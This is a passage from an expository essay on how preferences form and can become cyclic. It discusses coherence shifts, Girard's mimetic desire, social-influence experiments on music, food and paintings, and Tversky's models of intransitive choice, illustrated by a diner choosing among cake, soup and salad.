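The result also falls short of what Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis requires, because choosing the same face again doesn't show that someone has adopted a goal and will pursue it in new ways. A better test would be to convince Ana that she had often chosen salad last year and see whether she started buying it elsewhere or learned to make it at home. She would have to do so when she didn't expect anyone to find out, since otherwise she might only want to seem consistent.

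### Ratings that shift before anyone has chosen

In both self-perception and dissonance theories, preferences change after the choice. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, argue that much of the change happens earlier, while people are thinking about their options. In their first experiment, 50 people rated 100 snacks on a 100-point scale for how much they would like each as a daily snack, how pleasurable it was and how nutritious it was. They then chose one snack from each of 50 pairs and rated everything again.

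The gap in overall ratings widened by about 2.8 points in favour of the chosen snack. The gap in pleasure ratings also widened, by about 1.0, although pleasure is supposed to be one of the reasons for choosing. The change for nutrition was about 0.6 and not statistically reliable. If Ana takes the cake instead of the salad, she may afterwards rate it as tastier than she did before. This is a difficulty for accounts like Pollock's, in which a person values an option by adding up their likings for its features, because the overall value may partly cause those likings.

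The shift in overall ratings was larger when the two snacks' ratings had started closer together and when their features disagreed more. Suppose taste and health count equally. The cake scores 90 for taste and 30 for health, so it averages 60, and the salad scores 20 and 80, so it averages 50. Two other dishes could have the same averages but differ much less in their features, with one scoring 65 for taste and 55 for health and the other 45 and 55. Lee and Holyoak's results suggest that choosing between the cake and the salad would shift Ana's ratings more than choosing between the other two.

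In four further experiments, people did a different task between the first and second ratings, without knowing that they would later have to choose a snack. By the second rating, their ratings had already shifted in favour of the snack they later chose, and the shift was larger when the task was more like choosing.

| Task between the two ratings | Average spread in overall ratings |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two snacks | 4.2 |
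| Judging how similarly one would like them | 3.2 |
| Judging how similar they are | 2.2 |
| Saying when one would eat one of a pair | 1.7 |
| Saying when one would eat a snack shown alone | 1.2 |

These figures need care because Chen and Risen also found some spread among students who had not yet chosen. None of the five groups rated the snacks twice with no task in between, so we can't tell how much of the smallest figure, which was not statistically reliable by itself, comes from the artifact. Lee and Holyoak reply that the artifact alone would not make the spread depend on the task. Their argument is reasonable, though each task had a different group of participants. Lee and Holyoak conclude that thinking about an option makes a person's estimate of its value more precise.

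If they are right, some of the change that psychologists attributed to self-perception or dissonance comes from thinking harder about the options. Ana could come to prefer the soup while comparing it with the salad, before she has made a choice to interpret. This explains the blind choices less well, because those participants could not compare the destinations as they chose.

### Whether these processes remove cycles

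In Lee and Holyoak's first experiment, people's choices agreed more closely with the ratings they gave after choosing than with the ratings they gave before. (Across the later experiments, this improvement was not statistically reliable.) So these processes can make preferences more consistent, in that people's ratings of two options better fit their choice between them. Better agreement within each pair does not guarantee transitivity, which involves at least three options.

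Suppose that on three days Ana chooses cake over soup, soup over salad, and salad over cake. If each choice raises her liking for the chosen dish by one point and lowers her liking for the rejected dish by one point, her liking for each dish ends up where it started, because she chose each dish once and rejected it once. If each choice instead strengthens only her preference between the two dishes she was choosing from, her cyclic preferences become stronger.

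If Ana imagines a coherent agent, as in Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis, that agent would have an ordering of the three foods. No ordering fits all three choices, so she would have to treat at least one as a mistake. If she disregards the choice of salad over cake, the agent's ordering is cake, soup, salad. Disregarding cake over soup gives soup, salad, cake, and disregarding soup over salad gives salad, cake, soup. The hypothesis does not determine which ordering she would pick. She could also keep all three choices by deciding that the agent cared about taste on one day and health on another. She may never notice the cycle unless something else, such as losing money because of it, pushes her to settle the matter.

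None of these experiments could have detected a cycle, so none shows that inferring wants from choices, or thinking harder about options, removes cycles. Brehm and the others asked people to rate or rank items one by one, and a list of ratings or ranks is always transitive. Each of Lee and Holyoak's snacks appeared in only one pair. Egan and colleagues offered the apple with the banana and the banana with the cherry, but never the apple with the cherry.

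To test the idea, researchers would have to offer people all three pairs, let some of them review their choices, and then offer everyone the pairs again. They would also have to avoid a version of the mistake that Chen and Risen found, which could arise if they selected only people whose first choices formed a cycle. If those people had tossed a coin for each pair both times, three quarters of them would show no cycle the second time, even without a review. Researchers could show that the review made a difference only by including a comparison group that chose twice without reviewing their choices.

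## How wants are copied from other people

Ana's friends have all taken the soup, and she reaches for it too. She may only be copying their action, picking up what they picked up. She may also take their choice as a sign that the soup is good today. She may want their approval, or at least not want to be the only one eating cake. Or she may have copied the want itself, so that the soup appeals to her because it appeals to them.

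We can't tell these apart by watching her pick up a bowl. People copy each other's postures and gestures mostly without noticing, and *Enhancing activation in the right temporoparietal junction using theta-burst stimulation* describes evidence that they do it more after being excluded. In *Adults imitate to send a social signal*, Krishnan-Barman and Hamilton (2019) found that people in 30 pairs copied their partner's movements more closely when the partner was watching. So even copying a movement can serve a wish for approval.

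It helps to change Ana's situation in one respect at a time.

| What Ana has copied | Her friends will never know what she eats | She already knows exactly how good the soup is | The canteen stops selling soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | Still takes it | Still takes it | Doesn't look for it |
| Information about quality | Still takes it | Their choice has no effect | Looks for it elsewhere |
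| A wish for approval | Stops taking it | Still takes it | Looks for it only if they will find out |
| The want itself | Still takes it | Still takes it | Looks for it elsewhere |

Only a copied want remains after all three changes. In practice the influences mix, and information usually leads to a real want. If her friends' choice convinces Ana that the soup is good, she will want it for its taste, and may still want it long after she has forgotten how she learned it was good. An experimenter therefore has to rule out the other explanations to show that someone has copied a want directly.

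### Girard's triangle

In *Triangular Desire in Cervantes, Flaubert and Stendhal*, the literary scholar René Girard argues that people often desire an object because someone else desires it. He describes this desire as a triangle connecting the person, the object and a model, whom he calls the mediator. Don Quixote's mediator is Amadis, a knight in the romances he reads, and he pursues whatever he thinks Amadis would pursue. His squire, Sancho Panza, dreams of governing an island only because Don Quixote gave him the idea.

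In Stendhal's *The Red and the Black*, M. de Rênal, the mayor of a small town, wants to hire Julien Sorel as a tutor, mainly because he thinks his rival Valenod might hire Julien first. When Julien's father claims to have a better offer, the mayor assumes it came from Valenod and wants the tutor even more.

Girard later put the claim more strongly. Landy's *Deceit, Desire, and the Literature Professor* quotes him as writing that "human beings have no desire of their own" and that children have to learn how to desire. According to *Virtuous organizations*, he treated needs and appetites as natural, and only desires as learned from others. Ana's hunger would then be her own, even if her wish for soup came from her friends. But Girard also concedes that nobody taught Sancho to want the cheese and wine he sees in front of him, which exempts some wants for particular objects as well as hunger.

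It is also unclear whether the mayor has copied a want. He may want the tutor only as a means of not being outdone by Valenod, as Ana wanted to walk to the cash machine only as a means to something else. If Valenod left town for good and the mayor then lost interest in the tutor, he probably wanted only to beat Valenod. If he still wanted the tutor, his want would have become independent of the rivalry.

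### Whether copying leads to rivalry

Girard holds that when we desire what a model close to us desires, we try to take it from him, so rivalry is inevitable. The mayor and Valenod can compete because they live in the same town, while Don Quixote can't compete with Amadis, who is fictional. Girard later used this idea to explain all human violence and the origins of society, which he traced to the killing of scapegoats.

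Landy replies that copying what someone else wants leads to rivalry only when the thing is scarce. If two men are beside a lake on a hot day and one copies the other's decision to swim, they don't fight, because the lake has room for both. Similarly, a man who admires his friend's new phone is more likely to ask where to buy one than to attack his friend. Landy also argues that scarcity can cause rivalry without any copying. Countries fight over oil because people use it for heating and transport, regardless of who wanted it first.

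Girard rejected this explanation, arguing that scarcity alone doesn't make low-ranking animals challenge dominant ones. That shows at most that scarcity isn't always enough to cause conflict, not that copying is enough when there is plenty for everyone. Ana's friends have no reason to mind her taking soup unless the pot is nearly empty. Being copied can even be pleasant. *How choice and motor mimicry affect affiliation* reports an experiment in which people felt closer to partners who copied their choices than to partners who copied their movements. Gallese (2009) argues that imitation is neither good nor bad in itself and can lead people to identify with each other as well as to fight.

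A better defence of Girard is that people value some things partly because others lack them. Imas and Madarasz (2021) build an economic model of this idea and illustrate it with two siblings who each want whichever toy the other is playing with, however many toys there are at home. In their model, a person gets more value from an object when someone else wants it and can't have it, so a second identical toy would not end the siblings' quarrel. But rivalry in this model depends on a wish to dominate, so it doesn't follow from copying alone.

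### Where the first desire comes from

Landy also objects that some desires aren't copied from anyone. People with pica, an eating disorder, crave things like paint or candle wax. They usually hide it out of shame until they end up in hospital, so they can hardly have learned the craving from someone else. A defender of Girard could say that pica is an appetite and not a desire. But if we reclassify every uncopied desire as an appetite, the claim that all desires are copied becomes true by definition, and we learn nothing about people from it.

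The claim that every desire is copied has a further problem. Suppose Ana copied her desire for soup from Ben, who copied his from Carla. If the claim is true, Carla copied hers from someone too, and the chain goes back forever. That is impossible in a species with a finite history, so someone must have desired soup without copying anyone.

The mayor's story suggests a solution. The mayor may have only imagined that Valenod wanted the tutor, so a chain of copying can start with a mistake. Suppose Ana glances at the soup because the steam catches her eye, and Ben thinks she wants it and starts to want it himself. Ana sees him reach for the ladle and then wants it too. Each has copied the other, although neither wanted soup at the start.

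This answers the logical objection but leaves much unexplained. People mostly want things that taste good, keep them warm or bring them company. If desires began with random mistakes, we would expect people to want trays and napkins about as often as soup, so something besides copying must influence which desires start and which last. The theory also has to explain why people copy some models and ignore others. Girard says a vain person desires what someone he *admires* desires. If admiring someone involves wanting to be like them, the theory has to explain where that want comes from too.

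The weaker claim, that people copy many of their desires, avoids these problems, and Landy accepts it. The New York Review of Books says Girard built his theory on literary foundations, but we can't learn from novels how many desires people copy, because a novelist can give every character a mediator to suit the plot.

### Objects that someone else reaches for

*Your goal is mine* (Lebreton, Kawa and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people want an object more after seeing someone else try to get it. Participants watched short videos of everyday things such as food, toys, clothes and tools. Each object came in two colours. In one video a person acted to get the object, and in the other nobody did. Participants then rated how much they would like to have each object, and they gave higher ratings to the ones someone had tried to get.

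The design rules out several explanations. The researchers never showed the person's face, so a smile could not reveal that the object was good. Some of the comparison videos showed an object moving by itself, or a person who was present but didn't touch it, so neither the movement nor the person's presence alone could explain the result. The researchers also varied which colour the person chose from viewer to viewer.

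The effect was small, averaging 0.18 standard deviations of each person's own ratings in the original study, according to *Mimetic desire in autism spectrum disorder* (Forgeot d'Arc, Vinckier and colleagues, 2016). The researchers repeated the task in Canada with 20 autistic adults and 19 others, expecting a weaker effect in the autistic group, but found an average of 0.08 in both groups. That is less than half the original figure, even though they used only the 60 pairs of objects that had shown the largest effect before. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers retest only the items that did best the first time, but the result suggests that the effect for a typical object is even smaller.

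They also calculated that detecting a difference between autistic people and others would take more than 20,000 people per group, and inferred that there is no real difference. This doesn't follow, because the calculation gives a huge group size whenever two averages happen to be almost equal. With groups of about 20, the results are compatible with a true difference of up to roughly 0.12 in either direction, which is larger than the effect itself.

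This experiment comes closer than any other on social influence to showing a copied want. Viewers had no action to copy when they gave their ratings, and the person in the video could not approve or disapprove of them. The size of the effect was also unrelated to how much people enjoyed company, which is weak evidence against a wish for approval. It is harder to rule out that viewers took the action as information about the object. Someone who sees a hand pass over everything else and pick up a yellow mug may suspect that the mug is good. To test this, researchers could tell viewers that a coin toss had decided which object the person would reach for. The action would then be no evidence of quality, so if ratings still rose, that would be better evidence that people copy wants directly. Researchers could also test whether viewers would pay more for the object or look for one a week later,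 since people may rate an object slightly higher without trying to get it.

Lebreton and colleagues also scanned viewers' brains. Regions that respond to other people's actions seemed to influence regions involved in valuation, and the connection was stronger in people whose ratings changed more. Scientific American's *You want that?* cautions that this doesn't prove what each set of regions does, because the researchers could only observe activity and not remove a region to see what changed.

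### Expert opinions and download counts

People could plausibly copy an expert either for information or for approval. In *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects*, Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues (2010) asked 28 people to each list 20 songs they wanted but didn't own. Each person rated the songs and read about two music reviewers, whom they generally trusted to pick something they would like. In a brain scanner, they repeatedly chose between one of their songs and an unfamiliar one, saw which of the two each reviewer preferred, and then received a token for one of the two at random. The researchers then bought them the ten songs with the most tokens.

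People tended to rate a song higher afterwards if the reviewers had favoured it. The average influence was only 0.09 standard deviations and varied a lot from person to person. Seven of the 28 people liked a song less the more the reviewers favoured it.

Agreeing with both reviewers activated the ventral striatum, as did receiving a token for a preferred song, so agreement may itself be rewarding. Across the whole group, the reviewers' opinions did not change how strongly this region responded to getting the song, but the change in each person's response correlated with how far their ratings had moved. Campbell-Meiklejohn and colleagues call this clear evidence that social influence reaches basic value signals in the brain. That seems too strong, because the evidence is a correlation across individuals and the group showed no overall effect.

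They leave open whether people expected a well-reviewed song to sound better or expected others to think well of them for owning it. Other experiments provide evidence for each explanation. In *How Expert Advice Influences Decision Making*, the ventral striatum responded more when people learned that their adviser would be an expert rather than a novice, as we would expect if they valued the information. *The Behavioural Economics of Music* describes an experiment in which young people changed their ratings of songs after seeing how popular the songs were. Those who changed their ratings more had more activity in brain regions associated with unpleasant feelings, which suggests that they found it uncomfortable to disagree.

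In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts described an artificial music market from which they had removed most of the social pressure. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and freely download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", in which visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

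With the counts visible, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and different songs often became hits in different worlds. One song that ranked 26th among people who chose without counts came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. In a follow-up, Salganik and Watts showed people false counts that reversed the songs' order of popularity. Many songs then gained or lost real popularity in line with the false counts, although the very best ones recovered over time.

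Visitors could not win the approval of strangers they would never meet, so the counts most likely worked as information. The counts may only have led people to try certain songs, which each person then judged for themselves. A market can therefore produce very different hits without anyone copying another person's wants.

### Children who changed vegetables

In a 1980 study, the psychologist Leann Birch tested whether eating with peers who like different foods changes children's preferences. She first recorded how 39 preschool children ranked nine vegetables. She then seated a child who preferred, say, peas to carrots with three or four children who preferred carrots to peas. This child chose first on the first day, and the others chose first on the next three days. By the fourth day, the outnumbered children had shifted towards the vegetable they had originally liked less. When Birch later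 tested them individually, they also ranked it higher than before.

The later test suggests that the children's wants had changed, because a child who was only copying an action or trying to fit in would have little reason to rank carrots higher once the others had gone. But the children may not have copied the want directly. They had also eaten more carrots by then, so the others may only have got them to try something they turned out to like, much as the thirsty rats had to taste a solution before it gained its new value. A comparison group of children who ate the same amount of carrot by themselves could show how much eating with others contributed to the change.

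### Choosing paintings after seeing what others chose

*Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (Dvorak and Fischbacher, 2024) measures how people weigh what they already like against what others do, which none of the experiments above does. In the study, 174 students chose between paintings, and between possible answers to knowledge questions. They made the first 50 choices of each kind alone. Before each of the last ten, they saw what five other students had chosen when alone.

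The analysis assumes that liking and social influence combine. For a choice between soup and salad, the ratio of the probabilities would be

P(soup) / P(salad) = e^(λ(v_soup − v_salad)) × (s_soup / s_salad)^f

Here v is how much Ana likes each dish, λ is how much her liking counts, and s is the share of people she expects to choose each dish. The exponent f describes how she responds to others. If f is 0, she ignores them; if it is negative, she avoids what they choose; and if it is above 1, she is a conformist, meaning she follows a majority more than in proportion to its size.

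Suppose Ana at first expects an even split, and gives this expectation as much weight as having seen one person choose each dish. She then sees four of five people take soup, so her expected shares become 5/7 for soup and 2/7 for salad, a ratio of 2.5. If she likes both dishes equally and f = 1, she is 2.5 times as likely to take soup as salad. With f = 2, she is 6.25 times as likely. If f = 1 but she likes salad enough to make λ(v_soup − v_salad) equal to −1, she is only about 0.92 times as likely to take soup as salad, because her liking for salad and her friends' example almost cancel out.

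In every condition, both liking and social influence affected the students' choices. Liking mattered more for the paintings, and other people's choices mattered more for the questions, where those choices could indicate the right answer. This is what we would expect if people copy others partly to get information.

Dvorak and Fischbacher also tested the effect of being judged. In two versions of the experiment, an evaluator saw the choices of all six students and picked one student, who gained 10 euros in one version and lost 10 euros in the other. Suppose four of Ana's five companions chose painting A and one chose B, and the evaluator is equally likely to prefer either. If the evaluator rewards someone who shares her taste, Ana's chance of winning the money is ½ × 1/5 = 10 per cent if she joins the four and ½ × 1/2 = 25 per cent if she joins the one, so she does better by choosing B. If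 the evaluator punishes someone who doesn't share her taste, Ana has the same chances of losing money, so it is safer to join the four. The students relied more on their own liking when they expected a reward and conformed more when they expected a punishment. Being judged can therefore make people conform more or less in what they choose, but the experiment doesn't show that it changed what the students wanted, since nobody asked them to choose again in private.

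### How the experiment relies on transitivity

Dvorak and Fischbacher used related choices to work out what a student would have chosen without seeing the others' choices. They did not ask the same question twice, because a student might stick to the first answer to be consistent, which would hide some of the social influence.

They grouped the paintings in fours, which gives six pairs per group. A student compared five of the pairs alone, using a slider to rate each preference from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (strong). The sixth pair, A and B, came with information about the others. Suppose a student preferred B to C and C to A, both with a strength of 0.5. The method then estimates that the student prefers B to A by (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. If the comparisons with D put B ahead by 0.3, the final estimate is the average of the two, 0.4.

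This assumes transitivity, because it infers that a student who prefers B to C and C to A also prefers B to A. It also assumes that slider positions are amounts that can be subtracted from each other, because transitivity alone doesn't determine how A and B compare when a student prefers both to C.

Now suppose the student's preferences form a cycle, and she would choose A over B if asked directly. The method still predicts B. If most students have the same cycle, perhaps because the same features stand out to everyone in each pair, then the five others will also have chosen A when alone. When she sees their choices and chooses A, the analysis would classify her choice as conformity, even though she would have chosen A anyway. Cycles that differ from student to student would mostly add noise and make liking seem less important than it is. Dvorak and Fischbacher say that their estimates hold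 only if people's preferences don't systematically violate transitivity, and whether they do is disputed.

The researchers could count cycles in each student's choices among A, C and D, and among B, C and D, because the student compared all three pairs in each group alone. They could not do this for A, B and C, or for A, B and D, because the student chose between A and B after seeing what others chose.

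Some findings depend less on the assumption than others. Cycles should be about equally common whether students expect a reward or a punishment, so they can't easily explain the difference between those conditions. Cycles are probably more common with paintings, which people can compare in many respects, than with answers, which people compare only by how likely each is to be right. That would make liking seem less important for paintings than it is, but Dvorak and Fischbacher found that it mattered more for paintings than for answers. The estimate of exactly how much students conformed is less certain.

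### Preferences without a basic reward

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give social influence a much larger role. In their model, people's preferences come mostly from the people around them, and decisions don't depend on a basic quantity of reward. They compare a person deciding what to do with a language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly sampling a likely next word. They propose that the brain similarly samples a likely continuation of a sequence of past and present states, a process they call predictive pattern completion.

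For Ana, the sequence might include the canteen, her hunger, the bowls on her friends' trays and a remark she made last week about eating better. "Ana takes the soup" is one likely continuation. If similar situations usually continue the same way, we can say she prefers soup, but her preference is then a result of the process rather than an input to it.

Much of what people have seen and heard is other people's behaviour, so the model easily explains why they do what others do. Leibo and colleagues also hold that people follow norms because sanctions, meaning expressions of approval and disapproval, encourage some behaviour and discourage the rest. A person may follow a norm, such as how close to stand to someone, without being able to state it. In the model, copying an action and copying a want are less distinct, because both continue a familiar pattern. The model can explain why Ana would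 cross town for soup when none of her friends will know only if she has come to see herself as someone who likes soup, which is close to Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis.

Accounts that start from drives have the opposite strengths. Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains why food is worth more to a hungry animal, but it does not explain the influence of friends. The rats that suddenly sought the salt lever are a problem for a model based only on past patterns, because they had always backed away from the lever before. Leibo and colleagues are writing about people, and could reasonably add that bodily states form part of the sequence and that some of their effects are inborn. But this would make the body's needs one of the basic sources of preference after all.

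Dvorak and Fischbacher conclude that social norms are not arbitrary, because people's own preferences help to shape them, whereas Leibo and colleagues hold that norms are often arbitrary. The experiment with paintings does not settle this disagreement. The students' own preferences counted in every condition, but they were "intrinsic" only in the sense that nobody influenced the students at that moment. A student who prefers Monet to Picasso when alone may have grown up with a Monet print in the kitchen. To decide between the two views, we would need to know where the students' preferences came from, which would take a study that followed people from early childhood.

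Leibo and colleagues ask readers to judge their model by its usefulness, and don't claim that it describes how people really are. The drive model guarantees that a person's preferences at any moment form an ordering, but this model doesn't, because Ana's answer depends on what comes to mind when she considers a particular pair. She may think of what her friends are eating when she compares soup with salad, but of her plan to stay healthy when she compares salad with cake.

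## How comparing two options can produce a cycle

Suppose Ana's friends have taken the soup again. When she compares cake with soup, she thinks about taste and prefers the cake. When she compares soup with salad, she thinks of her friends and prefers the soup. When she compares salad with cake, she remembers her plan to stay healthy and prefers the salad. Each of these raw preferences has an ordinary reason, but together they form a cycle.

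Ana could not have these preferences if she gave each dish a single value and always preferred the dish with the higher value. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) points out that this holds however she arrives at the values. She could add up how much she likes each of a dish's features, as Pollock suggests, or estimate how much the dish would reduce her hunger. But each dish must keep the same value whichever dish she compares it with. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) calls this independent evaluation. In comparative evaluation, a person judges two options against each other to decide which is better.

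A single function can represent both procedures, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) explain in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*. Let v(x, y) be how strongly Ana prefers x to y, so that v(y, x) = −v(x, y). She prefers x when v(x, y) is positive. If she evaluates dishes independently, v(x, y) is just u(x) − u(y), and the strengths around any loop cancel:

[u(cake) − u(soup)] + [u(soup) − u(salad)] + [u(salad) − u(cake)] = 0

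Three numbers that add up to zero can't all be positive, so there is no cycle. If Ana evaluates comparatively, the strengths don't have to add up to zero, so all three can be positive and form a cycle. But strengths that don't add up to zero can still give an ordering. For example, strengths of 1, 1 and −5 rank cake above soup, soup above salad, and cake above salad.

### A different consideration for each pair

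In Dietrich and List's terms, different properties are salient to Ana in each of the comparisons that open this section. She can weigh taste, health and her friends' example the same way throughout and still end up with a cycle, because she never weighs all three at once.

The options themselves can determine which considerations a person uses. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy, in which people gave more weight to a dimension when they had scores on it for both options. Suppose a committee with this tendency compares three students for a scholarship:

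| Student | English | Maths | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | No mark |
| Y | B | No mark | A |
| Z | No mark | A | B |

The committee prefers X to Y because X did better in English, which both have taken. It prefers Y to Z because Y did better in history, and Z to X because Z did better in maths. Each student has one A and one B, so they would have tied if the committee had given every subject the same weight each time.

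People may also switch from one rule to another. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, consider three gambles:

- A pays $96 with a 90 per cent chance, $14 with 5 per cent and $12 with 5 per cent.
- B pays $96 with a 90 per cent chance and $12 with 10 per cent.
- C pays $96 with an 85 per cent chance, $90 with 5 per cent and $12 with 10 per cent.

A is better than B, because it replaces some of the chance of $12 with a chance of $14. B is better than C, because it replaces the chance of $90 with a chance of $96. Yet in earlier experiments about 70 per cent of undergraduates preferred gambles like C to gambles like A, perhaps because C lists two large prizes and A only one. Someone who spots the better gamble in the two simpler comparisons but misses it when comparing A with C would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. However, Birnbaum and colleagues found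 few people, if any, who really had these preferences.

### Majority rule

Ana might avoid this problem by using all her considerations every time. Suppose that on another day the soup is lentil, which she thinks is the healthiest dish on the counter. Most of her friends have taken salad, a few have taken cake and nobody has taken soup. Her considerations rank the dishes as follows:

| Consideration | First | Second | Third |
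|---|---|---|---|
| Appetite | Cake | Soup | Salad |
| Health | Soup | Salad | Cake |
| Imitation | Salad | Cake | Soup |

If she prefers whichever dish more of the considerations favour, she prefers cake to soup because of appetite and imitation, soup to salad because of appetite and health, and salad to cake because of health and imitation. Her preferences form a cycle again, even though each consideration ranks the three dishes in order and she uses every consideration in each comparison.

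This is the Condorcet paradox, which the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet discovered in voting. Elsholtz and List illustrate it with three voters whose rankings follow the same pattern as the rows of the table. Each voter ranks the options in order, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) applied similar reasoning to individuals and predicted cycles when people base their preferences on many criteria. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe his experiment, in which 17 of 62 students gave the cycle that majority rule predicts.

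Three considerations can each rank three dishes in 6 ways, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Majority rule produces a cycle only if each of the cycle's three preferences gets at least two of the three votes, which takes at least six votes. A ranking can agree with at most two of these preferences, so each consideration must agree with exactly two, and no two considerations can disagree with the same one. Only 12 of the 216 combinations meet this condition. If every combination were equally likely, majority rule would produce a cycle one time in 18, much less often than tossing a coin for each pair would.

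Requiring a larger majority of dimensions doesn't rule out cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone comparing two options on a dozen equally important dimensions, where one option is better on eleven. It is very tempting to prefer that option overall, but this rule can produce a cycle with just twelve options. Suppose the first dimension ranks them from 1 to 12, the second from 2 to 12 and then 1, the third from 3 to 12 and then 1 and 2, and so on. Each option from 1 to 11 then beats the next one on eleven dimensions, and option 12 beats option 1 on eleven. Requiring all twelve dimensions to agree would prevent cycles, but it would leave this person without a preference between any two of these options.

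### Adding strengths

Majority rule ignores how strongly each consideration favours a dish. Suppose we can measure this:

| Consideration | Cake | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appetite | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Health | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Imitation | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 6 |

These strengths agree with the earlier rankings, but the totals give an ordering: cake, soup, salad. Only the preference between salad and cake changes. Health favours salad by 3 and imitation favours it by 1, but appetite favours cake by 6.

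Adding strengths requires a rate of exchange between, say, hunger and health. If health counted double, soup would come first with 11, then salad with 9 and cake with 8. Any fixed rate gives an ordering, but different rates can give different orderings. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that majority rule appeals to people partly because they often find such trade-offs hard. They add that, according to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, every other way of combining rankings has some drawback too. Adding strengths avoids the theorem only because it uses more information than the rankings contain.

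### Ignoring small differences

Someone can also end up with a cycle by treating small differences as if they were nothing. Consider five lotteries, each of which pays either its prize or nothing:

| Lottery | Prize | Chance of winning | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 0.29 | $145.00 |
| 2 | $475 | 0.32 | $152.00 |
| 3 | $450 | 0.35 | $157.50 |
| 4 | $425 | 0.38 | $161.50 |
| 5 | $400 | 0.41 | $164.00 |

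Suppose Ana takes the larger prize unless the chances of winning differ by more than 0.05, in which case she takes the better chance. From lottery 1 to lottery 5, the chance of winning rises by 0.03 at each step while the prize shrinks, so she prefers each lottery to the next. But the chances in lotteries 1 and 5 differ by 0.12, so she prefers 5 to 1. Lotteries 1, 2 and 3 are enough to form a cycle, because she also prefers 3 to 1, where the chances differ by 0.06.

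Tversky calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because, as in a dictionary, the second dimension counts only when the first doesn't decide. His example is an employer who cares much more about intelligence than experience, but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. When two scores differ by three points or less, the employer hires the more experienced candidate. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give numbers that produce a cycle. A candidate with an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience beats one with 117 and three years, who beats one with 120 and no experience. But the candidate with 120 beats the one with 115, because their scores are five points apart.

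Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, show that the size of the threshold determines which cycles appear. We can see this by counting cycles among the ten possible sets of three lotteries:

| Largest difference in chances that Ana ignores | Sets of three that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.03 | 0 |
| At least 0.03 but less than 0.06 | 3 |
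| At least 0.06 but less than 0.09 | 5 |
| At least 0.09 but less than 0.12 | 3 |
| 0.12 or more | 0 |

With a very low threshold, Ana always takes the better chance, and with a very high one, she always takes the larger prize. Either way, her choices form a consistent ordering. Cycles appear only when some differences fall below the threshold and others above it. An experimenter who chose lotteries without knowing roughly how large a difference people ignore could therefore miss the cycles.

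Ana strictly prefers the lottery with the larger prize in each neighbouring pair, so the cycle does not depend on her being indifferent between them. She ignores the small loss in her chance of winning each time, but four such losses add up to a difference she cares about. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe the same pattern as a series of small trade-offs that people accept one at a time but reject when combined.

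### Adding up differences

Majority rule and thresholds both discard information about the options. Tversky's additive difference model shows that people can form cycles without discarding any. In this model, Ana compares two dishes one dimension at a time. She finds the difference between them on each dimension, decides how much that difference matters and adds up the results:

x ≽ y if and only if φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … ≥ 0

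Here u₁(x) is how good dish x is on the first dimension, and φ₁ converts a difference on that dimension into an advantage or disadvantage. A larger difference always counts for more, and φ₁(−δ) = −φ₁(δ), so an advantage for one dish is an equal disadvantage for the other.

Suppose the dimensions are appetite, health and imitation, with the strengths we used earlier. If Ana adds the differences, she gets the same ordering as before. But suppose φ takes the square root of each difference and keeps its sign, so that each extra unit of difference matters a little less to her than the last. A difference of 4 then counts as 2, and a difference of 9 counts as 3.

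| Comparison | Appetite | Health | Imitation | Sum of differences | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake minus soup | +3 | −4 | +2 | +1 | +1.15 |
| Soup minus salad | +3 | +1 | −3 | +1 | +1.00 |
| Salad minus cake | −6 | +3 | +1 | −2 | +0.28 |

The plain sums for the three comparisons add up to zero, as they must when each dish has its own value. The sums of square roots are all positive, so Ana prefers cake to soup, soup to salad and salad to cake. Her appetite strongly favours cake over salad, but taking square roots shrinks that advantage relative to salad's two smaller ones, which together outweigh it.

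Tversky proved exactly when the model is transitive:

- With one dimension, it always is.
- With two dimensions, it is transitive if and only if φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive number t, meaning that the two functions are the same apart from a change of unit.
- With three or more dimensions, it is transitive if and only if every function is linear, so that φ₁(δ) = t₁δ, φ₂(δ) = t₂δ and so on.

The condition is weaker for two dimensions because Ana has at most one advantage to compare with one disadvantage. Suppose the cake is better than the salad by *a* on the first dimension and worse by *b* on the second. She prefers the cake if φ₁(a) is greater than φ₂(b). If the functions differ only by a change of unit, so that φ₁(a) = φ₂(ta), she prefers the cake exactly when *ta* is greater than *b*. She would get the same answer by adding up each dish's values and comparing the totals. With a third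 dimension, she may have to add two advantages before comparing them with a disadvantage, and then the curvature of the functions can change the result.

When the functions are linear, the model gives the same preferences as adding up each dish's strengths separately. With three or more dimensions, any curve in the functions produces a cycle somewhere among the options the model covers, though not necessarily among Ana's three dishes. If she squared the differences instead of taking their square roots, she would rank the dishes soup, cake, salad. Majority rule is an extreme case in which every advantage counts the same whatever its size, while a threshold rule ignores differences below a certain size.

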